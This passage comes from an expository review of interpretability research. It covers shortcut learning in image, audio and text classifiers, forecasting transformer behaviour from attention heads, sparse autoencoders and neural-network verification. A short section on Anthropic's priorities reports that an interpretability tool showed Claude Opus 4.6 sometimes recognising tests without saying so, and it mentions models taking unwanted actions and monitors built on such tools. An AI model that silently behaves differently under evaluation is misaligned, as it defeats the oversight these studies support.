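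A map can reveal this fault only if the picture contains the tag. Someone who looks at the maps for ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one tagged picture. For a cue present in one picture in a hundred, the chance is about 10%.

The deep network ignored the tag but used padding to recognise aeroplanes. It needed square inputs, so the developers had padded the edges of the pictures, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this cue, although the maps showed it. They found it only with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar maps so that a person can review a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures.

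### Letters on COVID-19 X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis. A second dataset came from hospitals in one region of Spain.

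Networks were trained on each of two datasets and tested on both. For networks trained on the first dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 on that dataset to 0.70 on the other. For those trained on the second, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance.

The outside test revealed the failure, and the explanations helped identify its causes. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

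To check this, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which took the model's estimated probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, but the model still gave it a probability of nearly 99%, so it must have been using other cues as well. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect.

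The maps also suggested that the networks relied on how patients were positioned. The outside test could not reveal this cue, because positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets and so may have raised the outside scores too.

DeGrave and colleagues had suspected the training data from the start. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that such a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

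### Planted shortcuts and unsuspecting users

Published cases in which explanations revealed a shortcut don't show how often explanations miss one, because shortcuts that nobody noticed go unreported. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves.

The experiments used networks trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case, the training images of one class contained an added cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For a network to count as sound, that share had to stay below 10% for every cue.

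The researchers then scored how closely attribution maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, and anything above 0.75 is strong. For hand X-rays with the tag, maps of the faulty networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they usually highlighted this visible cue. But maps of the sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation checks, had the highest score in both cases.

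On images without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image; TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user defines; and a ranking of the most influential training images. The median ratings were:

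| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made participants somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. They rejected it only when they had both a warning and TCAV. TCAV can test for a cue only if somebody has already thought of it.

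*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) rates some explanation methods more favourably, judging them by whether explanations from models with a shortcut differ from those of models without one. But a developer usually has no shortcut-free model for comparison, and in their retraining experiments, Watson and colleagues found differences between explanations even when nobody had planted a shortcut.

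### What people make of an explanation

A classifier for fake reviews may treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants who saw only highlighted words either ignored them or invented reasons that did not match the model's behaviour. Participants who also got a description of the language pattern behind the words compared the model's reasoning with their own and relied on its predictions more selectively.

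An uninformative explanation can leave people less able to predict what a classifier will do than no explanation at all. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this result from experiments with 1,150 online participants.

Language models raise the opposite difficulty, because their explanations are easy to read and often persuasive. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a model's written reasoning helpful tended to accept its answer, and they got worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. They did better when they found the reasoning unhelpful, since most of those answers were wrong. The best format gave arguments for and against the answer. The study concerned wrong answers, not shortcuts, but a persuasive explanation that leaves out a shortcut would probably mislead people in the same way.

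### Automated searches

Recent work automates more of the search. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the stretches of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models describe each stretch, and a language model identifies recurring ideas in the descriptions. The method reliably uncovered planted shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of laughter to detect applause, without anyone naming the cue in advance, but a person still has to judge whether laughter is a legitimate sign of applause.

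*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for cues by looking at cases where a cue and the correct label disagree. Suppose exclamation marks usually accompany favourable reviews, and a classifier mislabels as favourable 30 of 100 unfavourable reviews with exclamation marks but only 50 of 1,000 without them. The difference is far too large to be chance. The method then alters the text to test whether the exclamation marks cause the errors or only occur alongside another cue that does. The screening step needs counterexamples in the data, so it could not detect this cue if every review with an exclamation mark were favourable.

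Researchers have also found misleading cues without explanations, by experimenting with the inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall one such case, in which many models for judging whether one sentence follows from another could answer correctly after seeing only one of the two. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability will make such discoveries more systematic, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

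*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests chest X-ray datasets by training a network to recognise one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checking whether that network can separate the positive images from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was a possible shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Saliency maps are poorly suited to finding such cues because a property like sharpness has no particular location in an image. However, the method tests only properties chosen in advance, and it doesn't show whether a model actually uses an available shortcut.

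### Removing a shortcut

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares ways to repair image classifiers when data are scarce. In one set-up, 98% of the images follow the shortcut, and each of the two kinds of exception has only eight training images and two validation images. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others.

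The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It makes a small change to an image that switches the model's answer. For example, it might change the grass under a cow to sand, which makes the model answer "camel". A teacher who knows the task sees that the animal is still a cow, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with the label "cow". This resembles Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping, except that the model's own behaviour identifies the cue. It can work even if the original data contain no cow on sand. Researchers can use an unbiased model as the teacher in large experiments, but a developer who already had such a model would use it instead of correcting the biased one.

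Most of the other methods need labels that mark which images contain the misleading cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, the clustering method that had found the aeroplane padding, but it worked poorly on complex cues and very rare exceptions. Choosing between repaired models was also unreliable. With two validation images of a given kind, for example, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

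### Training that constrains explanations

Developers can also use explanations during training. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives the model a reason along with each label. On three datasets with planted shortcuts, this produced higher accuracy on clean test data than ordinary training or a penalty on the model's gradients. The reasons are extra information, since they indicate which cue is correct.

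Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, wanted a similar benefit without asking anyone for reasons. They used about 11,000 camera-trap photographs of animals from four places, training on three and testing on the fourth. They first measured the faithfulness of explanations by restoring a blurred image's pixels in the order of importance the explanation gave them and recording how fast the model's score recovered. For ordinary networks, faithfulness fell from 0.778 on familiar places to 0.584 on unfamiliar ones. Explanations may therefore be less faithful where a model is used than where its developers checked them.

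Their training method blends two photographs, x and x′, of the same kind of animal from different places. It then requires the explanation g of the blend to match the blend of the two explanations:

g(τx + (1 − τ)x′) ≈ τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′),

where τ is the share of the first photograph. An explanation that spread importance evenly over all the pixels would satisfy this trivially, so a second penalty keeps the total attribution small.

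Average accuracy at the unfamiliar camera traps was 53.0%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.6% for invariant risk minimisation. However, Li and colleagues took both comparison figures from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gain.

They tested the two penalties separately only on another dataset, using PASCAL VOC photographs as the unfamiliar source:

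| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Small attributions only | 71.2% |
| Matching explanations only | 78.1% |
| Both | 80.2% |

The matching requirement clearly accounted for most of the effect. But it is also a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too freely. It does this by limiting how the model's gradients can vary from one image to another, and it does not necessarily steer the model towards the right cue.

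The linear cow-and-camel model shows why, if its gradient is used as the explanation. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so the two sides of the formula are always equal. The trained model therefore meets the requirement perfectly, even though it gets every swapped image wrong when the background is coded as ±2. The penalty on large attributions makes matters worse by favouring the background. To give an ordinary cow photograph a score of 4, a model that uses only shape needs a weight of 4, while one that uses only the background needs a weight of 2.

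This calculation doesn't explain Li and colleagues' results, because they used GradCAM maps for their photographs rather than simple gradients. To test whether the explanations mattered, they would have had to blend the same pairs of photographs and train on the usual labels, or smooth the gradients without using explanations. The nearest comparison is mixup, which blends random pairs of images and their labels, and which scored 74.3% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and 47.9% on the camera traps. Blending alone in that form is therefore not enough to produce the higher accuracy, but the experiments don't show whether better explanations caused it.

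Requiring a model to produce explanations can introduce a shortcut. In some text classifiers, one part selects a few words as the explanation and another part predicts the label from those words alone. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) finds that this design can create misleading correlations in clean data. For example, the selector might pick out a comma from favourable reviews and a full stop from unfavourable ones. The predictor could then get every label right using only the punctuation, and the explanation would correctly show that it had done so.

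### A rule that anyone can read

The rule "If the patient has asthma, the risk of death is lower" is a complete, interpretable model and its own faithful explanation, but it still relies on a shortcut. Logistic regression, which the 1990s project chose because people could understand it, had learned the same pattern, and the researchers had to correct the weight by hand. The interpretable models Rudin prefers would make such faults easier to find, but they can still learn them because they train on the same data as other models.

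Recognising the fault also takes knowledge that is not in the model. A doctor notices the asthma rule at once because it contradicts medical training. In a less obvious case, the curves of Caruana and colleagues' model show a lower risk score for patients with no recorded level of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. This is probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. The pattern is easy to read and sounds reasonable, but it would mislead a hospital that skipped the test to save money.

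## Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from a model's internals

An approver would like to inspect a network's internals while it processes familiar inputs and predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. The underdetermination argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a model's outputs on familiar data don't determine its outputs on unfamiliar data.

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer divides text into tokens and processes them in layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head gives a weight to each token up to that point and collects information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Researchers say the head "attends to" the tokens with large weights.

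To find out what a head contributes, researchers often ablate it. They replace its output or weights with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average over many inputs, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They can also insert activity from a different input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, copied one early module's activity while a network processed a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then inserted it while the network processed a recording of rain. The network's answer changed from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner".

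### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers on a task that two rules solve equally well. The input is a string of up to 40 brackets and the output is "true" or "false". Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from the left.

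The running count in this table is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

| String | Running count | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

The training data contained only strings like the first two, on which the rules agree. Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. They trained 15 models for each combination of settings, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. Every model scored at least 99% on new strings of the kind used in training.

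They then tested the models on 1,000 strings like `())(`, for which the counting rule always gives "true" and the nesting rule always gives "false". Sixty-six models answered "true" every time, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, answered "false" at least 90% of the time.

Another 18 models followed a rule that nobody had planned for, answering "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. That rule would score only about 75% on familiar strings, so the models must have been using something else on those. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, because many of the other one-layer models seemed to pick it up and then lose it. A leftover rule like this can determine a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs without detectably affecting its answers to familiar ones.

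### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention on familiar strings. They call a bracket a violation if the running count is below zero at that point, so the last two brackets of `()))` are violations. Each model produces its answer at a marker after the final bracket. An attention head tracks violations if, from that marker, it gives every violation more attention than any non-violating bracket, or gives every violation less. For example, a head with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 on the four brackets of `()))` would qualify.

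A head that does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both kinds of bracket qualifies as hierarchical. A model that only counts brackets does not need to distinguish violations, so a hierarchical head suggests that the model has learned the nesting rule.

A hierarchical head was a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule on more than half of these strings. But only 68% of the models that did so had such a head. The others may have spread their attention evenly, which lets a model average the brackets so far, counting opening brackets as +1 and closing brackets as −1. A negative average means that closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and a later layer can combine the signs of these averages to check the whole string. This method needs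 at least two layers, and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

The 96% figure is flattering, because two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway. A harder test is to rank models that played no part in setting up the forecast. Li and colleagues measured this by AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Forecast based on | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
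| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had already seen models with the same settings, the number of layers, number of heads and weight decay predicted behaviour better than attention measurements did. For models with a new combination of depth and weight decay, those settings were almost useless, while forecasts from attention kept much of their predictive value. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads even though they do not measure nesting, so forecasting did not require an interpretable pattern.

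### English questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "The cow does chase the dogs that do bark" becomes "Does the cow chase the dogs that do bark?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "The cow that doesn't moo does sleep". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the cow that moo does sleep?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does the cow that doesn't moo sleep?"

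All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and data order. The predictor of behaviour on unfamiliar sentences was an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of them mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences.

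Judging from the published figures, about 53 of the 79 models (67%) mostly followed that rule. Someone who predicted it for every model would therefore have been right nearly as often as someone who predicted it only for models with the head. Knowing whether a model has the head is still informative, because only about 8 of the 20 models without one followed the rule.

In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to it could equally well be doing so because it comes first, which would suggest the opposite rule. The researchers could tell which rule the head predicted only because they had also tested the models on unfamiliar sentences.

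### What happens when the heads are disabled

To test whether the bracket models depended on their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. The effect depended on the type of head. After this ablation, models with heads that always favoured violations became less likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

A more common type, the sign-matching head, attends more to violations when the string ends on one and more to the other brackets when it doesn't. Every unfamiliar string ends with a running count of zero, so a sign-matching head should attend more to the brackets that are not violations. Models with such heads tended to follow the nesting rule, but ablation made them even more likely to follow it, which suggests that the heads suppressed the rule. Replacing the attention with its average over many strings, or ablating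 one head at a time, gave the same result.

This result applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, and a forecaster would not have seen that behaviour. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to make models less likely to follow the nesting rule, whichever type of head the models had. The heads used for the forecast were therefore less paradoxical, on the whole, than the headline result suggests.

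Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. An engineer therefore can't conclude that a component is unimportant on unfamiliar data because disabling it changes nothing on familiar data. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. In the question models, however, ablating the predictive heads changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

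### Causal features in a language model

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict whether individual answers from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct will be correct. It uses tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the model's method. In one task, the prompt asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier research proposed that the model compares the price with each limit and answers "yes" if the price passes both comparisons.

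Swapping activity between prompts can locate one of these comparisons inside the model. Suppose prompt A asks whether a $5 item costs between $3 and $8, and prompt B asks whether it costs between $6 and $8. The correct answer is "yes" for A and "no" for B. If some part of the activity represents the comparison with the lower limit, copying that part from B into A should change the answer to A to "no". A search algorithm looks for the part whose swaps most often have the effect the proposed method predicts.

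Huang and colleagues test the answer to a new prompt with a technique called counterfactual simulation. They copy the same part of the activity from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and check whether the answers change as the proposed method requires. If they do, the model has probably made the comparison properly, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right. The technique doesn't need wrong answers to learn from, but it requires several extra runs of the model for each prompt.

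They compared it with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the activity at the last token of the prompt. The unfamiliar prompts changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency format or the language of the names. The results for two tasks, again measured by AUC, were:

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
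|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar prices but lost most of its predictive value when the currency format changed, much as a shortcut would. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings tested, but it had no advantage over confidence on the familiar version of MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their very incomplete account of how the model answers such varied questions.

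This technique is closer to a monitor than a forecast. Someone must run it on each unfamiliar prompt after the prompt arrives, so an approver can't use it to learn in advance which prompts will cause trouble. The tests used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but wrong answers would be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The method also relies on the right way to solve the task staying the same, which it wouldn't if the new prompts quoted one limit in dollars and the other in lira.

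### A failure predicted from a counting mechanism

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism inside a model to find an unfamiliar input on which it would fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. If the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, a space and "tin" bring it to 46, so the word fits. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to estimate these lengths.

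Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in its internal activity. Attention heads estimate this count by attending to the previous line break, and other heads compare it with the line width. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. To check this account, the researchers altered the activity that represented the count, and the model's line breaks changed accordingly.

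They then looked at what the same heads do in a wider range of text. In listings of code changes, some of them attend to the marker "@@", after which a line count may need to restart. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count. Inserting it did disrupt the count, and the model no longer predicted a line break where one belonged.

As a control, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 other pairs of characters at the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break remained the most likely prediction. A few, mostly pairs common in code, disrupted that prediction substantially, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention generally disrupted it more. This is good evidence that the mechanism explains the failure, and few people would have thought to test "@@" without knowing about the mechanism.

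But finding one failure is much easier than showing that no others exist. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into an estimate of the width, or how it handles documents whose width varies. They also had to observe the heads on code before they could make the prediction, because ordinary prose would not have revealed the role of "@@".

### An algorithm recovered in full

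The most complete account of a learned algorithm concerns a much smaller task, modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained to add on a 113-hour clock.

They found that the networks convert addition into rotation. On the 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to an angle of 270° and 5 to 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn and 60°, the position of 2. For the 113-hour clock, the network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combines two numbers using identities such as

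cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network widens this small margin by adding up the scores for several values of k, each of which ranks the wrong answers differently.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by examining the network's weights and activity and by ablating the parts that correspond to particular frequencies. They also used it to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. Measures based on the algorithm showed that it developed gradually. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts responsible appeared before performance on test data suddenly improved, so internal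 measurements gave an early sign of a change in behaviour that the test score did not yet show.

An account this complete lets someone work out the model's answer to any input, and later researchers have used recovered mechanisms to construct proofs. But the task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a developer could test them all. The inputs also all belong to the same small domain, and none presents an unfamiliar condition comparable to a wet runway.

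The account doesn't automatically apply to other networks trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings produced different circuits, and argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers them. Researchers were still working out the theory of this simple task three years after the original result, when *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analysed how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights in a two-layer network.

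### Whether successful prediction is enough

Researchers disagree about whether predicting a model's behaviour requires a causally faithful account of its internals. Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model actually uses can reliably indicate what it will do. Li and colleagues point out that other sciences make good use of correlations. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to differences in how well painkillers work, and a doctor could act on that without knowing the mechanism. Li and colleagues call their approach instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations, whether or not the things they describe are real.

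The two sets of results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models would follow. A head can help predict which rule each model will follow even if it plays no part in producing any particular answer.

The instrumentalist has to establish the correlation before relying on it, which is difficult. Li and colleagues could check theirs because they had measured how hundreds of models behaved on unfamiliar strings. Their forecast is therefore a statistical claim based on a sample of models, and a new training recipe is a distribution shift. That shift lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.73 on new settings. An approver usually has one large model and can't train hundreds of copies. Anyone with the unfamiliar inputs needed to test the copies could also test the model itself, and in the bracket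 task a few strings like `())(` would reveal the rule faster than inspecting the heads.

A causal account may not avoid this problem, even though a mechanism should have the same effects wherever it operates in the same way. The heads that switched behaviour and the weak correlation between ablation effects show that a component's causal role on familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar data.

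Familiar data may also be insufficient to determine what a part of the network represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine might respond to doctors or to men. Ablating it on familiar sentences would give the same result in both cases, and only a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could distinguish them.

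The causal account has a clearer advantage when someone wants to change the model. A developer who strengthened the sign-matching heads because they predict nesting would probably make the model worse at nesting. A forecast with a measured error rate could be enough for deciding whether to approve a model as it stands, provided the error rate came from models like the one under review.

Both kinds of claim need a check against chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that common methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with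 random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating its uncertainty. The 180 control insertions by Gurnee and colleagues and the held-out models in the bracket study are partial checks of this kind.

### Features that depend on the data

Heads and neurons in large models often respond to several apparently unrelated things, so many researchers look for more meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates the activity x in one layer as a sum of feature directions dᵢ:

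x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here b is a constant and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is never negative. Training reduces the approximation error and penalises large feature strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features, fewer than 300 of which were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to deception or to errors in code.

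Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature to change what the model writes, which is called steering. Templeton and colleagues found that the effects often matched their interpretations of the features, but said they had no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Their autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activity unexplained.

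The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that was found with chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text, even in the same model. An autoencoder trained on familiar data may therefore lack the feature that matters on unfamiliar data, or the feature may have a misleading label. Lee and colleagues add that steering may work on some inputs and fail or have side effects on others. In their November 2026 survey, Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift as the main limitation of mechanistic interpretability.

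Some researchers think the autoencoders are part of the problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are usually understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence against this. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged.

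If this holds widely, researchers could study a model directly and avoid one source of dependence on the data, but they would still have to choose the inputs on which to watch the neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply, stresses that choice. One of Goodfire's arguments is that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9%. But that figure is an average over the text Goodfire used, and an activation that hardly matters on average could still determine the response to a rare prompt.

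### Anthropic's change of priorities

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which produced both the autoencoder study and the work on line breaks, used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) announced that over the previous year the team had shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and Nanda, from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems and measuring the results.

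Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while the practical need for interpretability has grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write out may reveal less. Investigators also need to find out why models have taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems.

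In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers corroborated this with other methods.

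That is useful to an approver who worries that a model behaves differently when tested. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the wording of a description could help the second model even if the description is false of the first. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

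## Proving properties of a trained network

In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes a network's weights, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works. A proof covers inputs in the set that nobody has tested, including ones unlike the training data. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

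### Bounding and splitting

Many networks consist of weighted sums and the function relu(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

The two units are identical, so the output is always 0.

The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each unit lies between 0 and 1. From these bounds alone, the difference between the units could be anything from −1 to 1, so the method returns that range. The range is correct, since it contains 0, but it is far too wide because interval arithmetic does not use the fact that the two units always have the same value.

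Linear bounds retain part of that fact. Write z for x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, relu(z) lies between the lines z/2 and (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (z + 1)/2 − z/2 = ½ and, by the same argument, at least −½. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but α = 0 and α = 1 both return the limit to 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes.

The verifier can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into two cases according to the sign of z. If z is positive or zero, both units return z and the output is z − z = 0. If z is negative, both units return 0 and the output is also 0. The network is linear within each case, so standard methods can find its exact range.

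One split is enough here because the two units share an input. If n units can switch on and off independently, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Current verifiers therefore combine the two techniques. They first compute bounds for the whole input set. If those bounds don't prove the property, the verifiers split on a unit or cut an input's range in two, compute tighter bounds for each part, and discard the parts where the new bounds prove it. The linear bounds are enough to prove that the tiny network's output stays below 0.6, but proving that it stays below 0.4 requires the split.

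### Why no method is always fast

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can always quickly find one or rule one out. Such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems, because each can be rewritten as a question about a network.

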